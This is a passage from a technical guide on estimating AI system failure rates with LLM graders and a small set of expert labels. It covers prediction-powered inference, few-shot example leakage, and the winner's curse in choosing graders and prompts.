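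These weights don't have to add up to one, and kappa doesn't determine them. Suppose the team already uses grader A, which caught nine of the 12 bad answers and had one false fail. It is considering adding C, which caught eight, had two false fails and has a kappa of 0.67. If A also caught all eight of those answers, and C repeats A's false fail, the regression gives A a weight of 0.91 and C a weight of −0.09, and the 60 labels remain equivalent to about 155. If C instead caught the three bad answers that A missed, plus five others, and shares no false fails with A, its kappa is still 0.67, but the weights are 0.66 for A and 0.46 for C, and the 60 labels are equivalent to 255.

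A grader with a kappa of zero can deserve a large weight. For example, one grader's score might equal quality plus a bonus for length, while another's measures only length. If length is uncorrelated with quality, weighting by any agreement measure would discard the second score, but subtracting it from the first leaves only quality. A single grader's kappa can also be a poor guide to how many labels it saves. The harsh grader from the discussion of kappa has almost the same kappa as F, but its ρ² is 0.43 against F's 0.37. It saves more labels because PPI++ subtracts its harshness.

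In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use regression weights of this kind to estimate a model's accuracy separately for each topic or difficulty level. The signals can include graders' scores, the model's stated confidence and how much the graders disagree. They estimate the covariances among the signals from every item, labelled or not. In the running example, the ten covariances between pairs of graders therefore require no expert labels, and only the five covariances between the graders and the experts depend on the 60 expert-labelled items.

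### Useless graders that seem to help

Fitting those five weights on the same labels that measure the error makes the result look too precise. If *k* graders mark at random, a regression on *n* labels will still appear to explain, on average, *k* / (*n* − 1) of the variance. With 60 labels, that is about 8% for five such graders and about 34% for 20.

With 20 useless graders, the team would report a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 5.2 for the expert labels alone. The true standard error would be about 6.4, assuming roughly normally distributed grades, because random weights add noise to the estimate. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true failure rate only about 80% of the time. With five useless graders, it would contain the true rate about 93% of the time.

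Zhang and colleagues use a ridge penalty on the weights to limit the problem. Cross-fitting, which scores each labelled answer with weights fitted on other answers, gives a more accurate standard error.

A simpler option is to average the five grades and fit a single λ to that average. If the graders' errors were conditionally independent, the average would have a ρ² of 0.76, compared with an R² of 0.80 for the best possible weights. After allowing for the noise in fitting, the standard error would be about 2.5 points with the average and 2.4 with five fitted weights. Overlapping errors would increase both. The difference between the two methods is too small to justify fitting five weights on 60 labels, unless the team suspects that some of its graders are copies of each other or worse than chance.

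### What PPI guarantees

A 95% PPI interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time, however bad the grader is, provided that the team fixes the grader before looking at the labels and the experts label a large random sample. Plain PPI can still be less precise than the expert labels alone, as it is with D, but PPI++ avoids this in large samples by moving λ towards zero.

These results assume a large sample, and 60 labels are not always enough. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found their formulas least accurate below about 25 labels. With 20 labels and a grader that was right 95% of the time, the formula overstated the chance of detecting a difference by about 10%. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual PPI significance test could produce too many false positives on small samples, partly because the estimated variances and covariances were unstable. They add that estimating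 λ and the standard error from the same labels makes the estimated standard error too small.

Rare failures cause a different problem. Suppose 5% of answers are bad and a grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%, so it marks about 4.0% of answers as bad. A random sample of 60 answers has about a 30% chance of containing none of the grader's mistakes. The measured correction is then zero with no apparent uncertainty, and PPI gives an interval of roughly 4.0% plus or minus half a point, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

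In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests a rough fix for when the grader agrees with every expert label. The team adds two imaginary labelled answers, one that the grader wrongly fails and one that it wrongly passes. The two errors cancel out in the correction but keep its estimated uncertainty above zero. The team should report that it added them.

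PPI also can't correct for a biased sample, such as the earlier one of 60 answers that drew complaints, half of which were bad. If F's sensitivity and specificity are the same on these answers as on the rest, PPI estimates a failure rate of about 31% and PPI++ about 37%, when the true rate is 20%. PPI++ does worse because it relies more on the experts' fail rate, which this sample inflates.

A team that only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit can use a test that is valid at any sample size. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents one based on betting. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and uses each labelled answer to bet that the failure rate is below the limit. The team can accept the system if the money reaches ten units. If the failure rate is really above the limit,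 the money can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches ten units and the team wrongly accepts the system is at most 10%.

Park and colleagues' test runs bets with several values of λ and gives more weight to the values that have done best so far. In an example with a 10% failure rate and a limit of 12%, it settled on a λ of about 0.9 for a grader that was right 99% of the time, 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time and zero for one that was right 70% of the time. They prove that, when the accepted risk of error is sufficiently small, the test needs no more labels on average than the same kind of test without a grader.

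### Testing the intervals in evalstats

Arawjo built PPI corrections into evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. The package keeps λ stable with few labels by shrinking it towards a target estimated from the labelled data, and it also accounts for the uncertainty in λ. It gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 expert labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system being compared.

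In the main test, Arawjo ran the package 717,600 times on simulated data, with 15 to 1,000 items and two to ten systems. The intervals contained the true values about as often as they should for pass/fail marks, continuous scores and five-point ratings. This is strong evidence that the method works on average, but weaker evidence that it works in any particular setting, because each of the 7,176 settings had only 100 runs, enough to measure coverage to within about four percentage points.

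Arawjo also measured how closely a grader must agree with people to be worth using. At a ρ² of 0.4, combining the grades with the human labels gave an estimate as precise as one from about 1.5 times as many human labels alone. At 0.2, the gain almost disappeared in the worst case. For pass/fail marks, those values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. By this standard, D isn't worth using, E is doubtful and F is close to the recommended minimum.

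The correction was needed even when kappa was high. In one simulation with pass/fail marks, comparing systems on the raw marks of a grader with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time. With five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because agreement rises as the random noise in the grades falls, and less noise makes a small bias towards one system look statistically significant.

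A test on real essays shows that averaging a panel doesn't solve this. Six models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average of the six models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic, yet it differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). On average, the models overrated essays about being busy and underrated those about distance learning. After the PPI correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

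Arawjo repeated the correction 300 times, each time with a new random choice of 30 essays per topic, and it gave a false positive 5% of the time, as intended. Using only the 30 human scores per topic would also have avoided the false finding. Adding the automated graders made the estimate about as precise as one from 47 human scores per topic.

### Why a grader may at most double the labels

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that these savings are limited when the grader is no better than the system it grades. For pass/fail marks, no unbiased method that uses only the grades and the expert labels can beat PPI++, so the value of the labels can grow by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). If the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right, ρ² can't exceed one half. The value of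 the labels can then at most double, however many answers the grader marks.

If a grader makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers, at least half of the answers it fails are good. Its mistakes are the bad answers it misses plus the good answers it fails, while the bad answers are those it misses plus those it catches. The missed answers appear in both totals, so the grader must fail at least as many good answers as it catches bad ones.

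At a 20% failure rate, such a grader at best catches all 1,000 bad answers but also fails 1,000 good ones. Its ρ² is then 0.375, so 60 labels give an estimate as precise as 96 would without the grader, a factor of only 1.6. The factor approaches two only as failures become very rare.

In the running example the chatbot is right on 80% of answers, so the limit applies only to D, which is also right on 80%. A is right on 93%, so the limit doesn't rule out its factor of 2.6. Graders save the fewest labels on systems that rarely fail, whose failures are the hardest to find. If the developers improve the chatbot until only 5% of its answers are bad, B, C, D and E are all less accurate than the chatbot, and A is only slightly more accurate. With A's grades, 60 labels then give as precise an estimate as 113 labels alone, down from 155 before the improvement. With B's grades, they match 80 labels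 alone, down from 130.

The theorem assumes that the team chooses answers for labelling uniformly at random. Stratified sampling might do somewhat better, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely beat the limit within the strata for leading models. The limit also depends on how the grader's accuracy at grading compares with the system's accuracy at its own task. If grading is much easier, for instance because the grader has a reference answer, the grader can be far more accurate than the system. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the system can raise the factor to at most four. For graders that give probabilities instead of pass/fail marks, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for PPI, not for every unbiased method.

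The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With pass/fail marks, the best possible factor stayed below two except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the system it grades, and both are far better today.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a grader will save any expert labels. If 5% of answers are bad, a grader that fails a random 5% of them all agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and gives the right failure rate, but it saves no labels.

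### Ranking graders by the labels they save

Since the saving depends on ρ², a team estimating a failure rate should choose graders by ρ². Gao and colleagues adapt this into a score for graders used to compare two systems. On each input, they take the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automated scores. They square the correlation between these differences and average the result over all pairs of systems. A score of 0.4 means the grader saves about 40% of the human annotation.

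When two chatbots are compared, the differences between their marks from the grader can correlate much less with the differences between their marks from the experts than the marks do for either chatbot alone. Some questions are harder than others, and a grader whose marks depend only on difficulty will give both chatbots low marks on the hard ones. Its marks will correlate with the experts' for each chatbot but won't help to compare the two.

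The researchers tested the score on six translation datasets, each with 25 to 35 automated graders. It ranked the graders quite differently from the usual measures, which check whether a grader puts whole systems in the right order. It also separated the graders more clearly. On one English–German dataset, 412 of the 465 pairs of graders differed significantly under this score, compared with 306 under the measure used in recent translation competitions. Clearer separation doesn't prove that a ranking is better, but resampling experiments confirmed that the score closely tracked how much annotation each grader saved.

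The score ignores the sign of the correlation, because PPI++ can use a grader that consistently prefers the worse translation by making λ negative.

To compare two systems, the experts should label both systems' answers to the same inputs. Using different inputs raised the variance of the PPI estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

### Reusing labels for a new model

Suppose the developers release a new chatbot and the team wants to estimate its failure rate without paying for more expert labels. Reusing the old PPI correction doesn't work, because that correction depends on how many of the old answers were bad. If the new chatbot fails on 5% of answers and F's error rates stay the same, F marks 13.6% of the answers as failures. PPI subtracts the old 3.3 points and gives 10.3%, while PPI++ with the old λ gives 14.4%. Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 5%, because its correction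 uses only F's sensitivity and specificity. It would also have recovered the true 20% from the sample of complaints if F's error rates were the same there.

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the labelled data and the test data, while PPI became biased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that PPI++ can also reuse old labels without bias, but only if λ is 1/J, in which case it gives the same estimate as Rogan–Gladen.

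The drawback is that any change in the grader's error rates shifts the estimate, and dividing by J magnifies the shift. Suppose the new chatbot writes longer answers and F's specificity on them falls from 90% to 85%. F then fails 18% of the answers, and Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives an estimate of 11.7% instead of the true 5%.

The biology case mentioned earlier shows how bad this can get. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Mistral Large as one of the graders. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points:

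| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared labels, the correction made the error in the raw grades much larger. With separate labels for each model's answers, Rogan–Gladen no longer gave false confidence, but its interval was too wide to use. PPI++ correctly ranked the better model higher but estimated its lead at three times the true size, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. PPI++ should be close to unbiased with random sampling, so the overestimate may come from an unlucky split between labelled and test questions. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimate.

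The study recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before sharing labels. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, with a true difference of 0.3 points, but Rogan–Gladen with shared labels estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ with separate labels estimated that it was 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

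Checking whether J has changed requires expert labels for the new model, and a few dozen are too few to rule out a change that matters. A team that has those labels should usually use them with PPI++ to estimate the new model's failure rate. Reusing the old model's labels makes sense for a rough first estimate, or when the new chatbot's answers closely resemble the old one's and the grader's J is high.

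## Putting expert-labelled examples in the grader's prompt

So far the team has used its expert labels only to score and correct the graders, but it can also put some of the labelled answers in the graders' prompts. These are called few-shot examples, and they show a grader how the experts mark. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. Examples can convey standards that are hard to state in instructions, such as how serious an omission must be before an answer fails.

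Some annotation tools automate this. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, a guide to one such tool, describes a command that finds answers where people overruled the grader, puts a few of these corrections in the prompt, grades again and reports the change in kappa. The guide calls corrections the most informative examples, but they are also the labels most likely to be wrong. If a grader and an expert are equally accurate and err independently, the expert is wrong in half of their disagreements. Potato reduces this risk by taking the majority vote of several annotators, but a team with only one expert reading per answer can't do that.

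### What examples can gain

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025) compared four kinds of prompt on nine models, which checked whether about 200 AI-written answers covered the points in an expert's notes. The prompts contained no examples, the same examples every time, randomly chosen examples, or the labelled answers most similar to the one being graded (retrieval). The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a grader's positive marks that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

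| Grader | No examples | Fixed | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
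| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 91.4 |

Examples raised some models' scores by up to 9 points and lowered those of two small models by 5 to 13. Averaged over all nine models, the scores were 84.1 without examples, 85.9 with fixed ones, 84.3 with random ones and 84.7 with retrieved ones. With only 200 answers, differences of two or three points could be chance, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer retrieved examples.

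Retrieval did much better in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025). On questions from a data structures course, GPT-4o's marks correlated with the instructors' at 0.64 when the prompt had no examples, 0.80 with five random examples and 0.88 with the five most similar. Each example was another student's answer to the same question, and the prompt contained no model answer, so the examples partly served as an answer key. Es's graders already had expert notes, so the examples probably gave them less new information.

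Similar answers can also mislead a grader, because two answers may share most of their wording but deserve different marks. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, searched for such pairs and added an explanation of why each answer earned its mark and not the next one up or down. On a physics task with pass/fail marks, this raised accuracy from 75% with a random fixed set to 92%. But the method used roughly 130 to 250 labelled responses per task to choose and tune the examples. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), retrieved essays pulled the grades towards the latest examples, while a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay gave steadier results.

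Other studies found that adding examples had side effects. Three examples raised a grader's F1 by 2% in *CLEV* (2025), but the grader sometimes applied the examples' reasoning to questions that needed a different approach. *MedUPS* (2026), on diagnosing uncommon medical cases, found that examples showing only the answer made models less accurate, especially models that normally reason at length. *MedUPS* suggests that the examples encouraged short answers with too little reasoning.

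### Scoring an answer whose label is in the prompt

Suppose the team puts 10 of its 60 labelled answers in a grader's prompt, then scores the grader on all 60. If the grader is right on 80% of new answers but copies the expert's mark for any answer in its prompt, it gets all 10 examples and 40 of the other 50 right. Its measured accuracy is then 83%, which raises its log-odds weight from 1.39 to 1.61.

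Retrieval can be much worse, because the closest match to any labelled answer is that answer itself. If the team retrieves examples from all 60 labelled answers, the prompt for scoring each one includes the expert's mark for that same answer. Measured accuracy can then reach 100% while accuracy on the other 4,940 answers is still 80%.

Models don't always copy the label when the item they are grading also appears among the examples. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested two models on classifying reviews as positive or negative, with an exact duplicate of the review among the examples. GPT-NeoX gave the duplicate's label 94% of the time when that label was correct and 82% when it was wrong. For GPT-J, the figures were 91% and 74%. These models are far weaker than today's graders, which may copy more or less often. Copying wrong labels matters too, because a grader that repeats an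 expert's mistake is counted as agreeing with the expert.

Leakage also stops prediction-powered inference from correcting the grader's fail rate. If grader F copied all 60 expert marks, the measured correction would be zero. The team would report F's raw fail rate of 26%, plus or minus 1.2 points, instead of 22.7%, with no sign that anything was wrong.

The examples inflate a grader's score less when they make up a small share of the labels. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write small programs that grade responses, and its prompt included 10 examples from a 500-item validation set. They then used the same 500 items to select and weight the programs. Even if the examples had made a program with 80% accuracy grade all 10 correctly, its score would have risen only to 80.4%. The final results came from separate test items. With 60 labels, the same 10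 examples would inflate the score about eight times as much.

### Near-duplicates and answers to the same question

Removing the scored answer from its own prompt isn't enough if a very similar answer stays in, because that answer's label strongly influences the verdict. Lyu and colleagues found that randomizing the examples' labels made little difference when the examples were chosen at random, but did much more harm when the examples were the closest matches to the text being judged.

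Many answers in chatbot logs are related, because they respond to reworded or repeated versions of one question or come from the same conversation. Suppose the 60 labelled answers are five answers to each of 12 questions. When the grader marks one of them, retrieval will often find the other four. Their marks are a strong hint if the chatbot tends to get the same question right or wrong every time. If the grader is right on 95% of answers with a related labelled answer in the prompt and 80% of the rest, the team will measure 95% accuracy on the labelled answers. But if only one in ten of the 5,000 answers has a related labelled answer, the grader's accuracy across all 5,000 is 81.5%.

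Relatives cause no bias if they are just as common among the answers the team will grade later. A teacher who marks some answers to every exam question and leaves the rest to a model can fairly test the model with examples from the same question in its prompt. If the 60 labelled answers are a simple random sample, they have relatives in the pool about as often as unlabelled answers do. The bias appears when the team labels whole conversations together or applies the measured accuracy to new questions.

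*Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) describes a system that retrieves graded answers to the same question if it has any, and otherwise searches all its graded answers. A system like this needs separate accuracy figures for questions that already have graded answers and questions that don't.

### Giving graders different or identical examples

If only some graders get examples, leakage distorts the weights as well as the scores. Suppose five graders are each right on 80% of new answers, but one of them retrieves from all 60 expert labels and copies what it finds. After the team adds one right and one wrong verdict to each grader's tally, that grader has a log-odds weight of 4.11, and the others have 1.33 each. The panel then overrules it only when all four others disagree with it.

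Even without leakage, examples help some graders more than others. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts of four small models that check AI systems for compliance. On 44 cases, agreement rose by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 percentage points for three models and fell by 0.2 for the fourth, although the fourth model's agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. The weights should reflect such differences, but only if the team measures them on answers that are not in the prompts.

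Giving every grader the same examples might make their errors more alike. If an expert mislabelled one example, or if the long examples are all passes, the whole panel gets the same misleading hint. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Kohli mentions few-shot examples as a change that could alter the correlation between graders' errors, but did not test them. In the nearest evidence, Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a prompt style made no difference to error correlation on RewardBench (0.000, with an interval of −0.014 to +0.014). But a prompt style sets out how to answer, while examples also show which answers should pass. A cautious team can give each grader a different selection from the same small set of reserved examples, which needs no extra labels.

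### When most of the examples are passes

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how the mix of passes and fails in the examples affects a grader. One model answered questions about videos, and Llama 3.1 8B passed or failed each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Two people marked 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, agreeing with a kappa of about 0.69 on each, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. These answers stayed the same throughout, so only the examples could change the grader's verdicts.

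The researchers drew five sets of four examples. They left one out of the balance analysis because they had drawn it before they began controlling the number of passes. The other four gave these results:

| Dataset | Passes among the four examples | Grader passes | People pass | False passes | False fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 0.357 |
| NExT-QA | 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.168 |
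| NExT-QA | 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 0.301 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 0.195 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 0.340 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.211 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 0.354 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 0.209 |

When three of the four examples were passes, the grader passed 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. On NExT-QA its sensitivity fell to 24%, compared with 54% to 62% for the other sets. When three of the four were fails, there was no matching effect in the other direction.

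Agreement scores would not have revealed the problem. On NExT-QA, the grader given three examples labelled as passes agreed with people on 63.5% of answers, compared with 59% for the grader given the first balanced set, and its kappa was also higher. Weighting by either measure would have favoured the grader given three passes, even though it passed three quarters of the bad answers.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grader already leaned towards passing answers. It gives whichever verdict, "Yes" or "No", has the higher probability, and the examples shift those probabilities. Extra passing examples would therefore turn many borderline fails into passes, while extra failing examples would first have to overcome the lean. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not record the probabilities. With balanced examples, the grader passed about as many answers as people did,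 so the results don't show a lean. The reference marks could be too lenient to reveal one, though, because Claude sided with the more lenient person when the two disagreed.

The evidence for a one-way effect is also weak. It comes from one set with three passes and one with three fails, and the researchers used the same sets for both datasets. The set with three passes had a different mix of question types. A peculiarity of that set's four examples could therefore explain part of the jump.

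Results also varied widely with the choice of a single example. In a separate test on the full NExT-QA test set, the grader passed between 53% and 71% of answers, depending on which of five examples was used. With one example, the apparent gain over using no example was 16 points, but the average gain across all five was 5.9 points and not statistically significant. The example also went into the answering model's prompt in this test, so some of the variation may come from the answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging results over at least four draws.

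A team that picks examples at random will rarely get a balanced set when most answers are good. Four random picks from the 60 labelled answers include at least three passes 82% of the time. Using the grader's corrected mistakes as examples can produce the same skew. Five of Grader B's six mistakes were on good answers, so most of its corrections would be passes.

### New examples make a new grader

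The two balanced example sets in that study had the same number of passes, but the grader agreed with people on 13 more of the 200 NExT-QA answers and 15 more of the MSVD-QA answers when it used the second set. A team that changes the examples should therefore treat the result as a new grader, because the old sensitivity, specificity, weight and error correlations were estimated with a different prompt.

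The expert labels remain valid when the prompt changes, but the team has to run the new prompt on both the labelled and unlabelled answers and recalculate, because the PPI correction must come from the same grader as the marks it corrects. With retrieval, the grader consists of the model, the pool of examples and the search rule, so adding labels to the pool also changes the grader. If the team repeats this cycle on the same labels, it may choose a prompt that did well by luck.

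### What ten examples cost

Putting 10 of the 60 expert labels in the prompt leaves 50 for measurement, which raises standard errors by about 10% (a factor of √(60/50)). For F with PPI++, the standard error of the failure rate rises from 4.1 to 4.5 points.

The examples can make up for this by improving the grader. The variance is proportional to (1 − ρ²) / number of labels, so F's ρ² would have to rise from 0.37 to about 0.48. Cutting its false fails from five to three among the 48 good answers would almost be enough. With four examples, ρ² would only have to reach about 0.42, which is equivalent to one fewer false fail. Es's results suggest that strong models can improve by this much, but 50 labels are too few to confirm such a small gain.

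Balanced examples use up a large share of the fails, because bad answers are scarce. Using five fails and five passes leaves only seven of the 12 fails for estimating sensitivity, which raises its standard error by 31%. The remaining 50 answers are also no longer a random sample, since 14% of them are fails, down from 20%. The team can correct the proportions by weighting each remaining fail by 12/7 and each remaining pass by 48/43, provided it chose the examples at random within each group.

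Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, studied a similar trade-off for labels used to train a model rather than as examples in its prompt. They estimated the average rating of wine reviews, using each human label either to train the model or to correct its estimate with PPI, but not both. With 10,000 labels, the best share for training was about 10%. With 1,000, the smallest number they tested, correcting a prompted model worked about as well as training one and then correcting it. Using every label for training and none for correction gave errors two to three times as large as averaging the human ratings. Prompt examples need far fewer labels than training does, so the 10% share doesn't apply to them, but the last result is a reason not to use every label to improve the grader.

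### Keeping examples and scores separate

The team should choose its examples before it scores any grader, and leave them out of every score. *MedUPS* draws its examples from a reserved pool and excludes them from the evaluation. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) takes its examples only from training data, with a fixed rule that cycles through the labels. A very small set can still miss many labels. In that study, the three-example prompt for a six-label task left out half the labels, including the most common one.

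The examples don't have to come from the random sample. Answers that drew complaints, or labelled answers from an older chatbot, are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate but can still show a grader how the experts mark. If the team has two fails and two passes from such a source, it can use those as examples and keep all 60 random labels for measurement. It should check that no example is a near-copy of an answer in the random sample.

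If the team retrieves examples from its calibration set, it has to exclude the answer being graded and all related answers, including those to the same question or from the same conversation. Potato's safeguard removes only the correction for the answer being graded, so near-duplicates can still appear in the prompt. With rotating folds, as in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), the team can use every label for both fitting and checking, but related answers must stay in the same fold. If only a few examples are reserved, retrieval has little to choose from, so a fixed set is simpler and probably just as good.

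Once the team has chosen the examples, it should freeze each grader's whole prompt, including the instructions, the examples and their order, and record the model version. Each grader should then use the same prompt for both the labelled and the unlabelled answers. Chu and colleagues split their data 3:1:1 into responses for examples, tuning and testing, and froze the final example set before grading the test responses.

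## Dividing the expert labels between fitting and checking

Suppose a team uses its 60 expert labels to choose examples, graders and weights. Scoring the resulting panel on the same labels will overstate how well the panel works, because the team's choices favoured whatever happened to do well on those particular answers.

Suppose five graders are each right on 80% of answers and make independent errors. If each is scored against the same 60 expert labels, the highest of the five scores averages about 86%. A team that picks the top grader and reports its score will therefore overstate its accuracy, which is still 80% on new answers. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Choosing the best of several prompts creates the same bias, even though no model is trained. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that separate development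 and evaluation sets are needed to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate, not to stop the model from memorising answers.

The size of the bias depends on how many candidates the team compares and how often they disagree. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the choice of the best of several noisy scores. When all the candidates are equally good, their formula reduces to

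overstatement = κ × √(share of answers on which two candidates disagree / (2 × number of labels)).

Here κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the average highest value among draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per candidate. It is 1.16 for five candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 60 labels, the overstatement is roughly as follows.

| Equally good candidates | Independent graders, each 80% accurate | Similar candidates that disagree on 10% of answers |
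|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 20 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 7 points |

Five graders can form 16 panels with an odd number of members, and trying each panel with three weighting rules and four prompt versions gives 192 candidates. Most of these would agree with one another on nearly every answer, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it.

Picking the top scorer is still reasonable, since some of its lead may be real, but its score likely overstates its accuracy. In the running example, A agreed with the experts on 93% of answers, while the earlier shrinkage calculation puts its expected accuracy at about 90%.

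### Revising a prompt against the same answers

Teams often improve a grader's prompt in rounds. They look at the grader's mistakes, rewrite the prompt, regrade the same answers and keep the new version if it scores higher. Hu and Tang automated this loop with small Qwen models that classified questions, sorted messages from bank customers and solved maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other items.

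After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on the reused items exceeded true accuracy by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. The starting instructions were one sentence long, and the first rewrite often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so the loop had many chances to keep a version that scored well by chance.

Reusing the labels may also make real improvements harder to detect. Once a prompt is adopted because of a lucky score, every later version has to beat that score. Suppose the current prompt is right on 80% of answers but scored 86% on the team's 60 labelled answers. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 83% would usually score lower. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this but did not isolate the cause. In the one setting where they drew new items for every round, the final prompt was no better.

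Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a new version did no better than simply keeping any version that scored higher. Scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 items not used in the loop removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about six points. The team's whole calibration set has fewer than 64 items, so the team should limit itself to a few rounds of revision and set the number in advance.

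### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts reuse a test set by limiting what they learn from it. The analyst can study a training set freely but can query the test set, or holdout, only through the algorithm. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new prompt, the algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy results, the algorithm stops answering queries.

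Their experiment resembles weighting a panel of graders. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with a random label and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. They kept up to 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then predicted each label by a vote of those attributes. Because they had used the holdout to choose the attributes, the vote scored over 63% on it when its true accuracy was 50%, an error that Thresholdout prevented.

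The same thing happens on a small scale. If a team checks five graders that mark at random against a balanced set of 60 expert labels, and reverses the votes of any that agree with the experts less than half the time, the graders' majority vote will look about 60% accurate on those same labels.

But Thresholdout offers little help with so few labels. If the team wants ten answers that are all within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about a million holdout labels. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used a threshold of four points. But if the team splits 60 labels evenly between training and holdout, an 80%-accurate grader's scores on the two halves will differ by more than four points about six times in ten by chance alone, so the budget would run out almost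 at once.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) tightened the worst-case guarantees but found that they still needed extremely large samples to improve on using a fresh batch of labels for every query. Splitting the team's held-out labels across five queries would leave 12 for each, so the team is better off using them all for a single query.

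### One split or five folds

The simplest way to keep fitting and checking separate is to divide the labels once, but this leaves too few for either fitting or checking. Zhu and colleagues used three blocks in a ratio of 1:2:1, which would split 60 labels into 15, 30 and 15, before any are set aside for a final check.

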